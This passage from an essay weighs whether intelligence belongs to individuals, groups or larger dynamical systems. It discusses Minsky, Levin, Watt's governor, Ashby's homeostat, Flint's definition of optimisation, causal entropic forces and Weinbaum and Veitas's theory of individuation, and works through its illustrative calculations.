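Another argument starts from the parts of an individual mind. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky describes a mind as a large number of simple processes, none of which can think. He calls these processes agents, although they are much simpler than the agents in Legg and Hutter's definition.

Minsky's example is a child building a tower of blocks. A process called Builder turns on three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Add relies on Find, Get and Put. Builder by itself only turns other processes on and off, but together with everything it controls, it can build a tower. Minsky argues that an explanation of intelligence has to end in parts that aren't intelligent, because otherwise it would only leave a smaller mind to explain.

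The biologist Michael Levin makes the stronger claim that every organism is a collective of cells, which pursue their own goals and together pursue goals no single cell has. He follows the psychologist William James in treating intelligence as the ability to reach the same end by different means. In one experiment, Levin and his colleagues disturbed the development of tadpoles so that their eyes, jaws and other features were in the wrong places. Many still grew into frogs with largely normal faces, with the features moving into place along unusual paths.

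Levin attributes this kind of correction to networks of cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals. He suggests that some cancers begin when cells lose contact with the network and return to the goals of single-celled life. On his view all intelligence is collective, and a human being is only one of many levels of organisation at which it occurs.

This argument removes an objection to the bearer claim. If a collective of cells can be intelligent, then a crew isn't disqualified just because it has members. But the argument doesn't show that any particular group is intelligent. People waiting at a bus stop are also a collective, but they don't pursue anything together. Individuals can still be intelligent on this view. Levin attributes intelligence to cells, organs, organisms and groups, so the sailor has as good a claim to it as the crew.

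The individualist can add that the organism is often the most useful level at which to measure intelligence. A sailor can leave one crew and join another, and his employers want to know what he will do there, whereas his liver cells can't join another body without a transplant. But the usefulness of measuring intelligence in organisms doesn't show that only organisms can have it.

### The Sumerian scribe

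In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues that many of the great steps in evolution came when separate living things joined into a larger one, as when one microbe began to live inside another and became part of it. He thinks intelligence has also grown through combination.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, he, James Evans and Benjamin Bratton apply this history to people. They describe several earlier "intelligence explosions", each of which created a new social unit of thinking without improving individual brains. Language let people build on accumulated knowledge without having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. The three expect AI to continue this sequence by forming large societies of people and machines, and see an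 early sign in experiments where a single reasoning model seems to debate with itself.

Part of this history fits their conclusion badly. Citing the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, they say that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat. But Dunbar's hypothesis concerns the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which tends to be relatively larger in primates that live in larger groups. If group life led to larger brains, it improved individuals, which is the causal claim. The evidence is also in dispute. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

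The reply to Turing's remark also applies to language and writing, since a person who learns to read from a culture can then read alone. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue more directly that intelligence can belong to a system, using the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts. They say that the scribe didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy as a whole, and conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

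The scribe's ignorance doesn't show that the grain office is more intelligent than he is. A bee doesn't understand that it pollinates an orchard, but the orchard isn't more intelligent than the bee. A record of how the office dealt with trouble would be better evidence. If it cut rations sensibly after a poor harvest, and no official could have worked out the cuts alone, we would have good reason to credit the office with an ability that none of its staff had. Comparing the office's intelligence with the scribe's would still depend on which tasks were chosen, because the scribe could do things the office couldn't, such as learn a foreign language or find his way home across the fields.

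### Socially minded intelligence

On a middle view, individuals and groups can both be intelligent, but the intelligence of each depends on the other. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (Bingley, Haslam and Wiles, 2024) extends Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence to any group that has shared goals and acts as a unit. It measures success only at goals that somebody has specified.

They ask the reader to imagine surviving a plane crash on a desert island with a group of strangers. A high IQ may help a survivor get home. A united group with varied talents may do well together, but it could decide to stay on the island forever. Someone who wants to leave is better off if the survivors can act alone, in small parties or all together as the situation requires. That person can then work with the group while it shares the goal of leaving and split off when it doesn't.

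Bingley and colleagues call this flexibility socially minded intelligence. An individual has it to the extent that they can flexibly perceive, think and act with others towards their own goals. A group has it to the extent that its members can pursue the group's goals by switching between acting as a group, in subgroups and as individuals. A group whose members always act as a single group might still do well on the tasks used to derive the collective intelligence factor, but it would have no socially minded intelligence.

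The proposed measure of an individual's socially minded intelligence has a personal part and a social part. The personal part covers traits such as emotional intelligence and agreeableness. The social part depends on how much the individual shares a sense of identity and goals with the people around them. A sociable person with nobody to work with therefore has no socially minded intelligence, but can gain some just by joining a suitable group. The best group for an individual isn't always the most effective one. A researcher who wants to be first author on well-known papers may do better in a divided laboratory that lets her claim the credit than in a close-knit one that shares it evenly.

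This view is stronger than the causal claim, because the colleagues train the researcher and their presence is also part of what is measured. But it is weaker than the bearer claim, because the intelligence directed at her goals still belongs to her, just as the power to open a door belongs to the key. The amount of intelligence has meaning only relative to a particular group and goal, so the view includes a version of the relativity claim.

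An individualist could call the personal part intelligence and the social part opportunity. The researcher who moves to the divided laboratory will be first author on more papers, but few people would say that the move made her more intelligent. Bingley and colleagues reply that testing people alone isn't neutral either, because it leaves out every situation in which cooperation would help. It therefore underrates those who usually solve problems with others and may overrate those who work by themselves.

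That is a good criticism of solitary tests, but it doesn't require counting colleagues as part of a person's intelligence. A tester could put each person into several groups and record how much better each group did with that person in it. A laboratory hiring the researcher would want that figure. A university deciding whether to break up her current laboratory would also need to know how much of her success depended on her colleagues there.

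## Intelligence as the behaviour of a dynamical system

Some researchers have tried to explain or define intelligence in terms of dynamical systems. They look at how a system's state changes over time, for example whether it returns to the same condition after a disturbance. This approach suits a ship's crew, because researchers don't have to decide in advance which part of the system is navigating. The main objection is that it counts too many systems as intelligent. A ball released anywhere on the sides of a valley ends up at the bottom, but hardly anyone would call the ball intelligent.

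### Regulation without a planner

The steam engine in an eighteenth-century mill had to run at a steady speed even though the load and the steam pressure kept changing. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two ways to control the speed. One is to measure the speed, compare it with the target, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to turn the throttle valve, turn it, and start again. Such a device needs separate parts for measuring, calculating and acting that pass numbers to one another.

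The engineer James Watt used a simpler device. Two arms, each with a metal ball at the end, hang from a spindle that the engine's flywheel turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder gives this equation for the angle θ between the arms and the spindle:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

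Here ω is the engine's speed, n is the gear ratio (so nω is the spindle's speed), l is the length of the arms, g is gravity and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term pushes the arms out, the second pulls them down and the third slows them. The arms settle at the angle where the first two terms cancel, given by cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns once a second, they settle at about 60 degrees. At four-fifths of that speed, they settle at about 39 degrees. The angle of the arms sets the valve, which in turn affects the engine's speed. The arms and the engine therefore affect each other continuously, and no part of the device calculates how far to open the valve.

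Van Gelder uses the governor to suggest that thinking might work in a similar way, without claiming that the governor itself thinks. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) contrasts this idea with the dominant view that cognitive agents are digital computers.

The philosopher William Bechtel objected in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. He has a point, since anyone who knew the gearing and the length of the arms could work out the speed from the angle once the arms had settled. But van Gelder had already argued that the angle doesn't correspond to the speed while the speed is changing. When a machine in the mill stops and the load falls, the engine speeds up before the arms rise. On either view, the governor controls the engine without a part that plans.

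If somebody reversed the governor's linkage so that rising arms opened the valve, the engine would run faster and faster, and the governor couldn't correct the fault. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from this kind of reversal. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing. The position of each magnet determined the current that its unit sent to the others, so the movement of every magnet depended on all four. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a stepping switch in its unit changed how strongly, and in which direction, the unit responded to the currents it received. Ashby took these settings from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until a setting brought the magnet back. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations.

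When Ashby reversed a connection in the homeostat by hand, its magnets swung out of range and its switches stepped until the machine was stable again. No part of the machine stored a description of a good setting or chose one for a reason. But blind search is slow in larger machines. If twenty units each had one chance in two of landing on a suitable setting, and all had to be right at once, about one trial in a million would succeed.

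The governor and the homeostat are both regulators, which keep some quantity within limits. If we rank regulators by the disturbances they can recover from, the homeostat ranks above the governor. But a household thermostat is a regulator too, so regulation is a much wider category than intelligence. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby argued that brains adapt the way the homeostat does. His claim is about how intelligent behaviour could arise, and it doesn't imply that everything that regulates itself is intelligent.

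### Coupled systems

The computer scientist Randall Beer applied the same mathematics to whole animals and robots. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, treats an agent and its environment as two dynamical systems that continually affect each other:

dx_A/dt = A(x_A; S(x_E))

dx_E/dt = E(x_E; M(x_A))

The agent's state is x_A and the environment's is x_E. The function S gives the environment's effect on the agent's senses, and M gives the effect of the agent's movements on the environment. The quantities after the semicolons are parameters. In an isolated system, parameters stay fixed, but here the agent and the environment keep changing each other's parameters.

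Suppose a helmsman moves the rudder towards port at a rate proportional to how far the bow points to starboard of the course, and the ship turns at a rate proportional to the rudder's angle. If the ship is tied up at a quay with its bow off course, he keeps moving the rudder further over. If the rudder jams to one side, the ship goes round in circles. When the ship is under way and the rudder works, the ship keeps weaving from one side of its course to the other. Neither the helmsman nor the ship produces this weaving alone, and for this reason Beer holds that an agent and its environment are in general jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. In a later talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, he says that the proper unit for analysing the mechanisms of behaviour is the entire system of brain, body and environment.

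Joint responsibility for behaviour doesn't by itself make the pair the bearer of intelligence. If a better helmsman also eased the rudder back towards the middle as the ship turned, the same ship would settle on its course. The improvement would come from him, even though he could show it only by steering. Beer's equations let an investigator change either the helmsman or the ship and keep the other the same, so they are a good way to find out how much each contributes. But someone first has to decide which quantities go into x_A and which into x_E.

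In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* (2003), Beer studied a simulated agent that moved from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. He produced its nervous system with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly copies and varies the best performers in a population. He then analysed the best agent at three levels, starting with brain, body and environment as one system, then the interaction between agent and environment that produces the behaviour, and finally the properties of the neurons that make the agent respond as it does. The method therefore also allows the agent to be studied separately.

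The genetic algorithm ranks agents by a score that depends on the experimenter's decision that catching circles is good. The coupled equations would apply equally well to an agent that caught diamonds. In the 1995 paper, Beer treats an agent as adapted to its environment when the coupled system changes in a way that satisfies some constraint. For an animal, the constraint might be that its energy never runs out. This is closer to a definition of survival than of intelligence, and it only separates systems that satisfy the constraint from those that don't.

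In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks applied the idea to intelligence, writing that it is determined by the dynamics of interaction with the world. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected drink cans from offices. The part that located a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and made the arm reach when they stopped turning. Brooks held that a robot's intelligence comes partly from its situation and its physical contact with the world. This is closer to saying that the world helps cause the robot's intelligence than to saying that the intelligence belongs to the robot and the world together. He also held that intelligence is in the eye of the observer, so he offered no scale for rating Herbert's.

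### From a broad basin to a small target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint describes more exactly a tendency that governors, homeostats and animals share. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad set (the basin of attraction) towards a smaller set (the target set), and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way.

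Calculating the square root of 2 is a simple example. Newton's method starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. From 1 it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, which is right to four decimal places. If somebody then overwrites the estimate with 3, the next four values are 1.8333, 1.4621, 1.4150 and 1.4142. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Here the target set is a single number and the basin includes every positive number. A negative estimate would lead to −1.4142 instead, and an estimate of zero would stop the calculation, because it would require dividing by zero.

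Flint finds the same root with gradient descent, which moves the estimate down the slope of (x² − 2)² in small steps. He says the basin includes every number the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. With the step size in his program, an estimate of 100 would jump to about −3,899 and then past 200 million. Newton's method gets from 100 to 1.4142 in nine steps, so it can recover from a disturbance that the gradient descent program cannot. This is one way Flint's definition can rank systems.

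Flint always considers the whole physical system, so he includes the computer along with the number. He also describes a team building a house in a sealed chamber with food, materials and plans. If somebody pulled down a wall overnight, the builders would rebuild it the next day. A ship's crew also fits the definition, because when it corrects a wrong bearing, the estimated position moves back towards the true one.

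Some optimising systems, such as a robot moving a vase, have one part that does the optimising and another that it works on. Flint calls this division duality and argues that a tree doesn't have it. A tree grows towards its full size, and can grow a new trunk if somebody cuts it down at the base, but no part of the tree makes the rest grow. The DNA doesn't do this, because every cell has its own copy and damage to a few copies would hardly affect the tree. DNA also does nothing without the rest of the cell.

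The AI researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether a man's liver is optimising for money, given that he couldn't earn any without it. Flint replies that such questions generally have no answer, like the question of whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. If a crew resembles a tree, then it is the same mistake to ask whether the navigator or the chart does the navigating. This undermines the view that intelligence belongs to individuals, but it also weakens the argument that intelligence belongs to a larger system because the system's parts are indispensable. The crew needs the chart, but the man needs his liver too, and we can't infer from this what role either plays.

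### A ball rolling into a valley

Flint's definition excludes some things that settle or stay in place. Billiard balls come to rest, but moving one in mid-game changes where they all stop. A satellite nudged into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a drop that has escaped. Flint accepts, however, that a ball in a valley satisfies the definition, because it will reach the bottom wherever it starts on the slope and however someone pushes it on the way down.

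*Defining optimization* discusses the difficulty under the heading "Attractors as boring optimization". An attractor is a set of states towards which a dynamical system moves. This movement can count as optimisation, but most people are interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. A related worry is that an observer could label any outcome a system reached as its target. Flint's requirement of a broad basin helps, because the system must also reach that target from other starting points.

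Flint answers the problem of the ball by arguing that optimisation comes in degrees. If somebody puts a barrier across the slope, the ball alone will stop there, but a robot whose job is to get it to the bottom will lift it over. The valley with the robot recovers from more kinds of disturbance than the valley alone, so it is a stronger optimising system. On this view there is no sharp line between the ball and the robot, and the ball is near the bottom of the scale.

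The scale is hard to use because adding the robot also adds ways to fail. Changing a single bit of the robot's memory could disable it, while almost no change that small would stop the ball. Since each system survives disturbances that the other doesn't, their order depends on which disturbances count and how much weight each gets, just as the order of agents on Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the weights of the environments. Comparing basins requires a similar choice about how to measure the size of a set of states.

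Even when the disturbances are fixed, robustness and intelligence do not always occur together. Flint writes that no human-made machine can recover from damage as a tree can after somebody cuts through its trunk. A ranking by that kind of recovery would place an oak above a chess program. He also classes a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass as an intelligent system but not an optimising one. Like that network, a student who sees the answer to a problem at once has no wrong estimate to correct, and most people would take the speed as a sign of intelligence.

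Another of Flint's measures, retargetability, separates the ball from the robot more clearly. A few tiny changes to the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the hill, and it would overcome barriers on that route as well. But no tiny change would redirect the ball. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once. Retargetability is closer to what Legg and Hutter measure, since they test the same agent on many goals, but it doesn't require learning. An engineer might easily give a robot a new goal in the valley it was built for, and then find that it couldn't function in the next valley.

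Someone could also narrow the definition to systems that have something at stake. Barandiaran's *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* defines a kind of autonomy in which a system keeps its essential variables within the limits it needs to survive. The system must do this by adjusting how it interacts with its environment, through a process separate from those that build and maintain its body. A ball has no such variables, because it remains a ball wherever it stops. A tree has them but responds largely by growing, so it may not qualify either. This is a principled reason to exclude the ball, but it would also exclude a chess program, so it defines one way of being alive and adaptable better than it defines intelligence.

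### Keeping future paths open

Flint's definition allows any target. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that one tendency, to keep as many futures as possible within reach, could explain adaptive behaviour in general. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, began with the entropic forces of ordinary physics. A stretched rubber band, for instance, pulls back largely because its molecules can arrange themselves in more ways when it is slack. They replaced present arrangements with paths into the future and defined the causal path entropy of a starting state X as

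S_c(X,τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

The integral covers every path x(t) that the system could take from its present state x(0) up to a time horizon τ. Pr is the probability of a path, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which puts the result in physical units. The entropy is high when many different paths are about equally likely. The causal entropic force at the present state X₀ is then

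F(X₀,τ) = T_c ∇_X S_c(X,τ), evaluated at X₀

The symbol ∇_X gives the direction in which the entropy rises most steeply, and how steeply, and T_c sets the strength of the force. So the force pushes the system towards states from which more futures are possible.

A counter starts on the first of five squares in a row. It moves one square left or right at each step and can't leave the row. It has two possible two-step paths from either end square, three from the squares next to them and four from the middle. If every path is equally likely, the entropy, leaving out k_B, is ln 2, or 0.69, at the ends and ln 4, or 1.39, in the middle. The force therefore pushes the counter towards the middle.

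Wissner-Gross and Freer found the same thing when they simulated a particle in a box. They then applied the force to a cart with a pole hanging from it, and the cart swung the pole up and balanced it. They explain this by saying that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little extra energy. In a third simulation, a large disk that couldn't fit into a tube released a small disk from inside it by knocking another small disk into the tube. In the last, two disks in separate compartments pushed down together on two handles, which pulled a third disk within their reach. Experimenters have given chimpanzees and some birds similar puzzles, and Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the disks' behaviour as the spontaneous emergence of tool use and social cooperation.

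Kappen (2013) argues in *Comment* that the formula doesn't explain these results. In the simulations, random jolts from a heat reservoir act on the forced parts with the same strength wherever those parts are. Kappen shows that when time passes in steps, the path entropy is a sum of terms that depend only on this noise, so the entropy is the same from every starting state and the force is zero.

The row of squares shows why the treatment of the walls matters. If a counter stays where it is whenever a step would take it off the row, it has two equally likely moves from every square, and so four equally likely two-step paths. The entropy is then the same everywhere, and nothing pushes the counter to the middle. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation assigns zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region. But they also say that objects bounce off the walls elastically, and Kappen replies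 that a bounce only mirrors paths without reducing their number. He accepts that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the box or the pole. If time is continuous, the entropy becomes infinite, and the standard fix requires a comparison with a reference motion, which the original paper doesn't specify. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, says that he had published the main relations between force and entropy a decade earlier, and considers the claim about adaptive behaviour only partly true.

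Kappen's objection to the theory is serious, though the behaviour in the simulations still needs an explanation. Other critics asked whether the theory had anything to do with real intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up, since real particles don't obviously behave this way. The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, defends the paper as a thought experiment of a kind physicists often find useful. He is less impressed by a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, which claimed that its software could earn money trading stocks. He asks whether the software had made any money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulation.

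Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that the system "self-determines what its own objective is". In one sense it does, since nobody programmed the cart to balance the pole. But the general objective, more future paths, is always the same, and the experimenters chose which objects to apply the force to, how strong to make it and how far ahead to count paths. They also chose to call one of the disks a tool, and the simulation would have run the same way without that label.

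An ordinary ball in a valley doesn't meet this definition, because it rolls down under gravity. A strong enough causal entropic force might push it up to the rim, from where it could go either way. However, intelligent behaviour often closes off options. A crew that skilfully brings its ship into a narrow berth has fewer places to go than it had at sea. A defender of the theory could reply that a ship in port has more futures over a long enough horizon, because it can take on fuel. But anyone who can lengthen the horizon until the theory fits can explain almost any action. As for ranking, Wissner-Gross and Freer say that an agent's advantage depends on both the strength of the force and its horizon, but the theory doesn't specify how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

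*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) extends the idea to groups. It assumes that animals choosing among branching options spread evenly over the final options. If the left branch leads to one final option and the right branch to three, a quarter of the animals should go left. This prediction doesn't require the group to have any intelligence of its own.

### Brains, swarms and satisfaction

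The computer scientist Carlos Gershenson describes systems by how they process information, whatever they are made of. In *Intelligence as information processing*, he notes that the standard mathematical model of a computer gives its result only when it halts, and that nothing outside it changes its program or data once it starts. Minds, like the governor, seem to run continuously. He still thinks comparing minds to computers is useful if "computer" means anything that transforms information.

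By his definition, an agent is intelligent if it transforms its own or its environment's information to increase its satisfaction. Satisfaction (σ) measures how far the agent has fulfilled its goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer decides what the goals are, where the agent ends and at what scale to look. If an ant colony finds a rich source of food but fifty foragers die on the way, an observer who treats the colony as the agent, with stored food as its goal, will conclude that σ has risen, while one who treats each forager as an agent whose goal is to survive will conclude that σ has fallen to zero for the fifty that died.

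This allows Gershenson to treat brains and swarms in the same way, even though a swarm has no single brain and its members process information separately. He argues that the difference in material doesn't limit what either could do in theory, though in practice brains work much faster and scale better. He also points out that individuals who leave some of their information processing to their group or surroundings can become less able themselves. A plotter who has always had a hoey might never learn to work without one. A group could then perform better while its members' own abilities declined, and a test of individuals would show only the decline.

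Whether the ball counts as intelligent depends on the observer. If an observer says that the ball's goal is to be low and that its motion transforms information, its satisfaction rises as it rolls. Gershenson could reply that nobody gains anything by describing a ball this way. He cites Mario Lagunez's suggestion that a system must act and an observer must then judge the action by some criteria, and he concludes that no behaviour is intrinsically intelligent. This strong form of the relativity claim also limits the comparisons we can make with σ. If a colony scores 0.8 at gathering food and a chess player scores 0.6 at winning games, the scores are on the same scale, but we can't use them to decide which of the two is more intelligent.

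*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a physical quantity that could apply to any system, whatever mechanism it uses:

χ = W ÷ I

The measure divides W by I, where W is the causal work that a system is expected to perform on its environment over some period, and I is the amount of information it irreversibly processes in that time, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A system that does 10 units of work for 2 nats scores 5, while one that does 100 units for 50 nats scores 2, so a more efficient system can score higher than a more powerful one. The measure counts influence on the world whether or not it serves a purpose. The theory therefore has a second, goal-directed version that counts only influence that serves a given task, which somebody has to specify.

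### AI research without agents

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, want AI researchers to rely less on the idea of an agent. They call systems "agentic" if they seem to pursue goals, as assistants based on large language models do, and "agential" if they produce and maintain themselves, as probably only living things do at present. In their view, words such as "beliefs" and "planning" add nothing mathematical to an account of a language model, which does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. They worry that these words lead researchers to try to engineer vague mental states instead of improving the mathematics. They recommend studying the dynamics of whole systems, learned models of the world, and materials whose physical properties do some of the computing.

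Gardner and Baulin accept that talk of agents can be a useful rough guide. Such talk isn't made false by the fact that a system runs on arithmetic. Watt's governor obeys an equation, but an engineer can still correctly say that it regulates the engine. A coding assistant's instructions are usually more useful than its arrays of numbers for predicting what it will do next, but explaining why it fails on unfamiliar problems may require the lower-level description.

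Gardner and Baulin also complain that thermostats and even soap bubbles can qualify as agents under broad definitions. Definitions of intelligence based on attractors have the same problem, since a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley also settles into a stable state. Researchers who stop talking about agents will therefore still have to say which of the many systems that settle into a stable state they consider intelligent.

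## Intelligence as the process that forms agents

A dynamical description can omit agents, but someone still has to choose its variables. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015; journal version 2017), Weinbaum and Veitas start earlier, with the process by which agents, their surroundings and their goals form, which they call open-ended intelligence. They reply directly to Legg and Hutter, shifting the question from what it means to be intelligent to what it means to become intelligent.

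### What Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out

Weinbaum and Veitas say the usual definition of intelligence omits three things, including how the boundary between agent and environment forms. In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent is separate from the start, with fixed channels for observations, actions and rewards. But an animal begins as a single cell, which becomes a lump of identical cells and only later a body with senses and limbs. If that process involves any intelligence, the model can't measure it.

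The model also omits how goals form, since its agents always have the goal of collecting reward. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that general intelligence begins earlier, when something works out what the problem is. They reject the idea of a "universal goal" that would cover all particular goals, because any actions that served some of those goals would harm others. Leike and Hutter's theorem about policies supports this objection, since each of two different policies does better than the other in some environment.

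They also say the definition leaves out interaction between agents whose goals are still taking shape, and that it excludes environments containing other intelligent agents because nobody can work out in advance how such agents will respond. The second claim is too strong. Legg and Hutter allow any computable environment, and a computer program can include another agent that learns and changes its goals. But the formula can't represent a change in the goal of the agent being tested. If a novice joins a ship's crew for the money and comes to care about navigating well, an evaluator who rewards him with money will still score him by how much he earns.

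These omissions are faults only if a definition of intelligence should include what is missing. A definition of height, for example, doesn't have to explain how children grow. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2014) argue that people's general competence comes from a long process of development, and that this process is therefore the key to understanding how intelligent behaviour emerges. This is a version of the causal claim, and they need a further argument to show that the process is itself intelligent.

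David Hume held that all knowledge comes from experience, but experience seems to require someone to have it. Immanuel Kant replied that the mind must already have categories such as space and time, but then we have to ask where it got them. On this problem, Weinbaum and Veitas follow the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who tried to explain how both the subject and the objects of experience arise from something that is neither.

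### Two people arguing

The main concept, individuation, comes from another French philosopher, Gilbert Simondon. It is the process by which an individual comes to exist. Simondon started with this process and regarded an individual as a passing stage of it, always with the potential to become something else. According to Weinbaum and Veitas, most thinking about individuals instead follows Aristotle in starting with finished things that have definite properties.

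Weinbaum and Veitas illustrate this with two people having an argument. The argument is metastable, meaning that it holds together for now but could still change. One person may suddenly understand the other and change her mind, or their differences may grow into a crisis. The argument continues because the two see things differently but have to act together. Each wants to keep a conviction and persuade the other, and these desires are examples of what the paper calls intensities, the tensions that drive change. If the two agree on a point, the tension falls and they have a new piece of shared understanding. If they find that they disagree more deeply than they thought, the tension rises, and the argument may even end in violence.

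Sometimes the two sides don't share signals. Strangers without a common language may not know whether a strong hug is friendly or threatening, so they have to work out what their signals mean while working out how to deal with each other.

Transduction is Simondon's name for the way such a process advances. Weinbaum and Veitas write it as a chain of structures (S) and operations (O):

S₁ → O₁ → S₂ → O₂ → S₃ → ...

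A structure is how things stand at some point, and an operation changes one structure into another. Each structure limits what can happen next. Suppose a couple disagree about selling their house (S₁), and one of them asks what it would cost to mend the roof (O₁). Once they have a figure, they agree that the roof needs mending but disagree about who should pay (S₂). A question about savings (O₂), which would have been irrelevant before, now makes sense. If the same operations and structures recur, the couple develop settled ways of dealing with each other. The pair then has an identity of its own, though some disagreements remain and could still change the pair or break it up.

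A program that rewrites itself works in a similar way, because the data its code can change includes the code itself. By contrast, a ball rolling into a valley moves through a fixed landscape. In individuation the landscape can change too, including the number of variables needed to describe it. Flint's definition of optimisation also does without a separate agent, but it requires a fixed target set.

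Weinbaum and Veitas claim that nobody can deduce the outcome of such a process or infer it from earlier cases, because every incompatibility is unique. But forecasters can predict many storms from what storms have in common, even though no two are identical. A counsellor who has watched hundreds of couples argue about money might likewise make a good guess about how the next couple's argument will turn out.

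### Layers, habits and changing crews

To make the process more concrete, Weinbaum and Veitas describe populations of agents in layers. They define an agent as anything that can affect others and be changed by them. This definition requires much less than Legg and Hutter's model, and an agent doesn't need to have goals. Groups that form in one layer are the individual agents of the layer above, as when neurons form brains or people form organisations.

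Each layer limits the ones next to it. A lower layer supplies parts whose stable features restrict what they can combine into. A higher layer favours some interactions below it over others. For example, a person's social life can cause stress that affects organs and cells, and a mutated cell can grow into a tumour that damages an organ and leaves the person unable to work.

Groups begin when some agents happen to affect one another more often or more strongly than they affect the rest. This creates a faint boundary around them, which will probably fade unless the agents form habits. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore add a rule that agents whose states are already compatible become more likely to interact again. Connections between neurons similarly strengthen when the neurons fire together. In a room with speakers of several languages, people soon give up on those they can't understand and return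 to those they can, so groups that began by accident become more distinct. Agents can also become more compatible by adjusting their behaviour to one another.

Some groups reach operational closure, in which each process depends on others in the same network and helps sustain others. In a living cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals the reactions need. Such a network maintains itself and has a stable identity.

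According to Weinbaum and Veitas, most individuals are less settled than this. They have fluid identities, passing through a series of closed networks C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, each sharing most of its members with the one before. A ship's crew that replaces two sailors a month changes little from one month to the next. After a few years, none of the original sailors may be left, and the crew may navigate quite differently. Weinbaum and Veitas think intelligence expands mainly in this middle range, where there is some order to build on but room for something new.

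Weinbaum and Veitas argue that an agent's values can also form gradually through interaction, much as prices do in a large market. When several vendors sell the same goods, their prices may vary widely at first, but the differences shrink as buyers and sellers exchange information. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, need a reward before they can measure intelligence.

### Measuring a cluster

To detect clusters, Weinbaum and Veitas adapt a measure that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed in his work on consciousness. It uses entropy, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something's state. A flag that is equally likely to be red or green has an entropy of 1 bit. The integration of a population P is

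I(P) = Σ H(pᵢ) − H(P)

H(pᵢ) is the entropy of agent i alone, and H(P) is the joint entropy of the whole population. If the agents are independent, their individual entropies add up to H(P) and integration is zero. Integration rises as the agents' states become more dependent on one another.

A subset X forms a distinct cluster if its members share much more information with one another than with everyone else. The cluster index compares the two:

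CI(X) = I(X) ÷ MI(X, P − X)

Here P − X is the rest of the population, and MI is mutual information, the amount that one part's state reveals about the other's:

MI(X, P − X) = H(X) + H(P − X) − H(P)

An index of 1 or less means there is no distinct cluster, and an index far above 1 means there is one.

Suppose four sailors, A, B, C and D, each raise a red or a green flag once a minute, using both colours equally often. A and B always match, and so do C and D. The two pairs match each other 75 per cent of the time. Each sailor's flag has an entropy of 1 bit. The four flags together have 1.81 bits, which is 1 bit for the first pair's colour and 0.81 for whether the second pair matches it. So the integration of the whole population is 4 − 1.81, or 2.19 bits.

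For A and B, integration is 1 + 1 − 1, or 1 bit. Their mutual information with C and D is 1 + 1 − 1.81, or 0.19 bits, so their cluster index is about 5.3. For A and C, integration is only 0.19 bits and mutual information with the other two is 1.81 bits, so their index is about 0.1. By this measure A and B therefore qualify as a cluster, although nobody marked them as one beforehand.

That is useful for a theory about how boundaries form, though someone still has to decide that the flags are what matters. The index also can't distinguish influence from coincidence. If A and B each followed the same printed list, they would match perfectly without affecting each other. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that integration doesn't show whether information flows both ways, and that it leaves out what the signals mean to the agents.

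The omission of meaning is a serious gap for agents as complex as people. *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (Veitas, 2019) discusses an example from the British physicist Donald MacKay. Someone absorbed in a book hears that it is raining and doesn't react. The message has still had an effect, because the reader will now take an umbrella if they go out. An observer who recorded only what the reader did would miss this effect.

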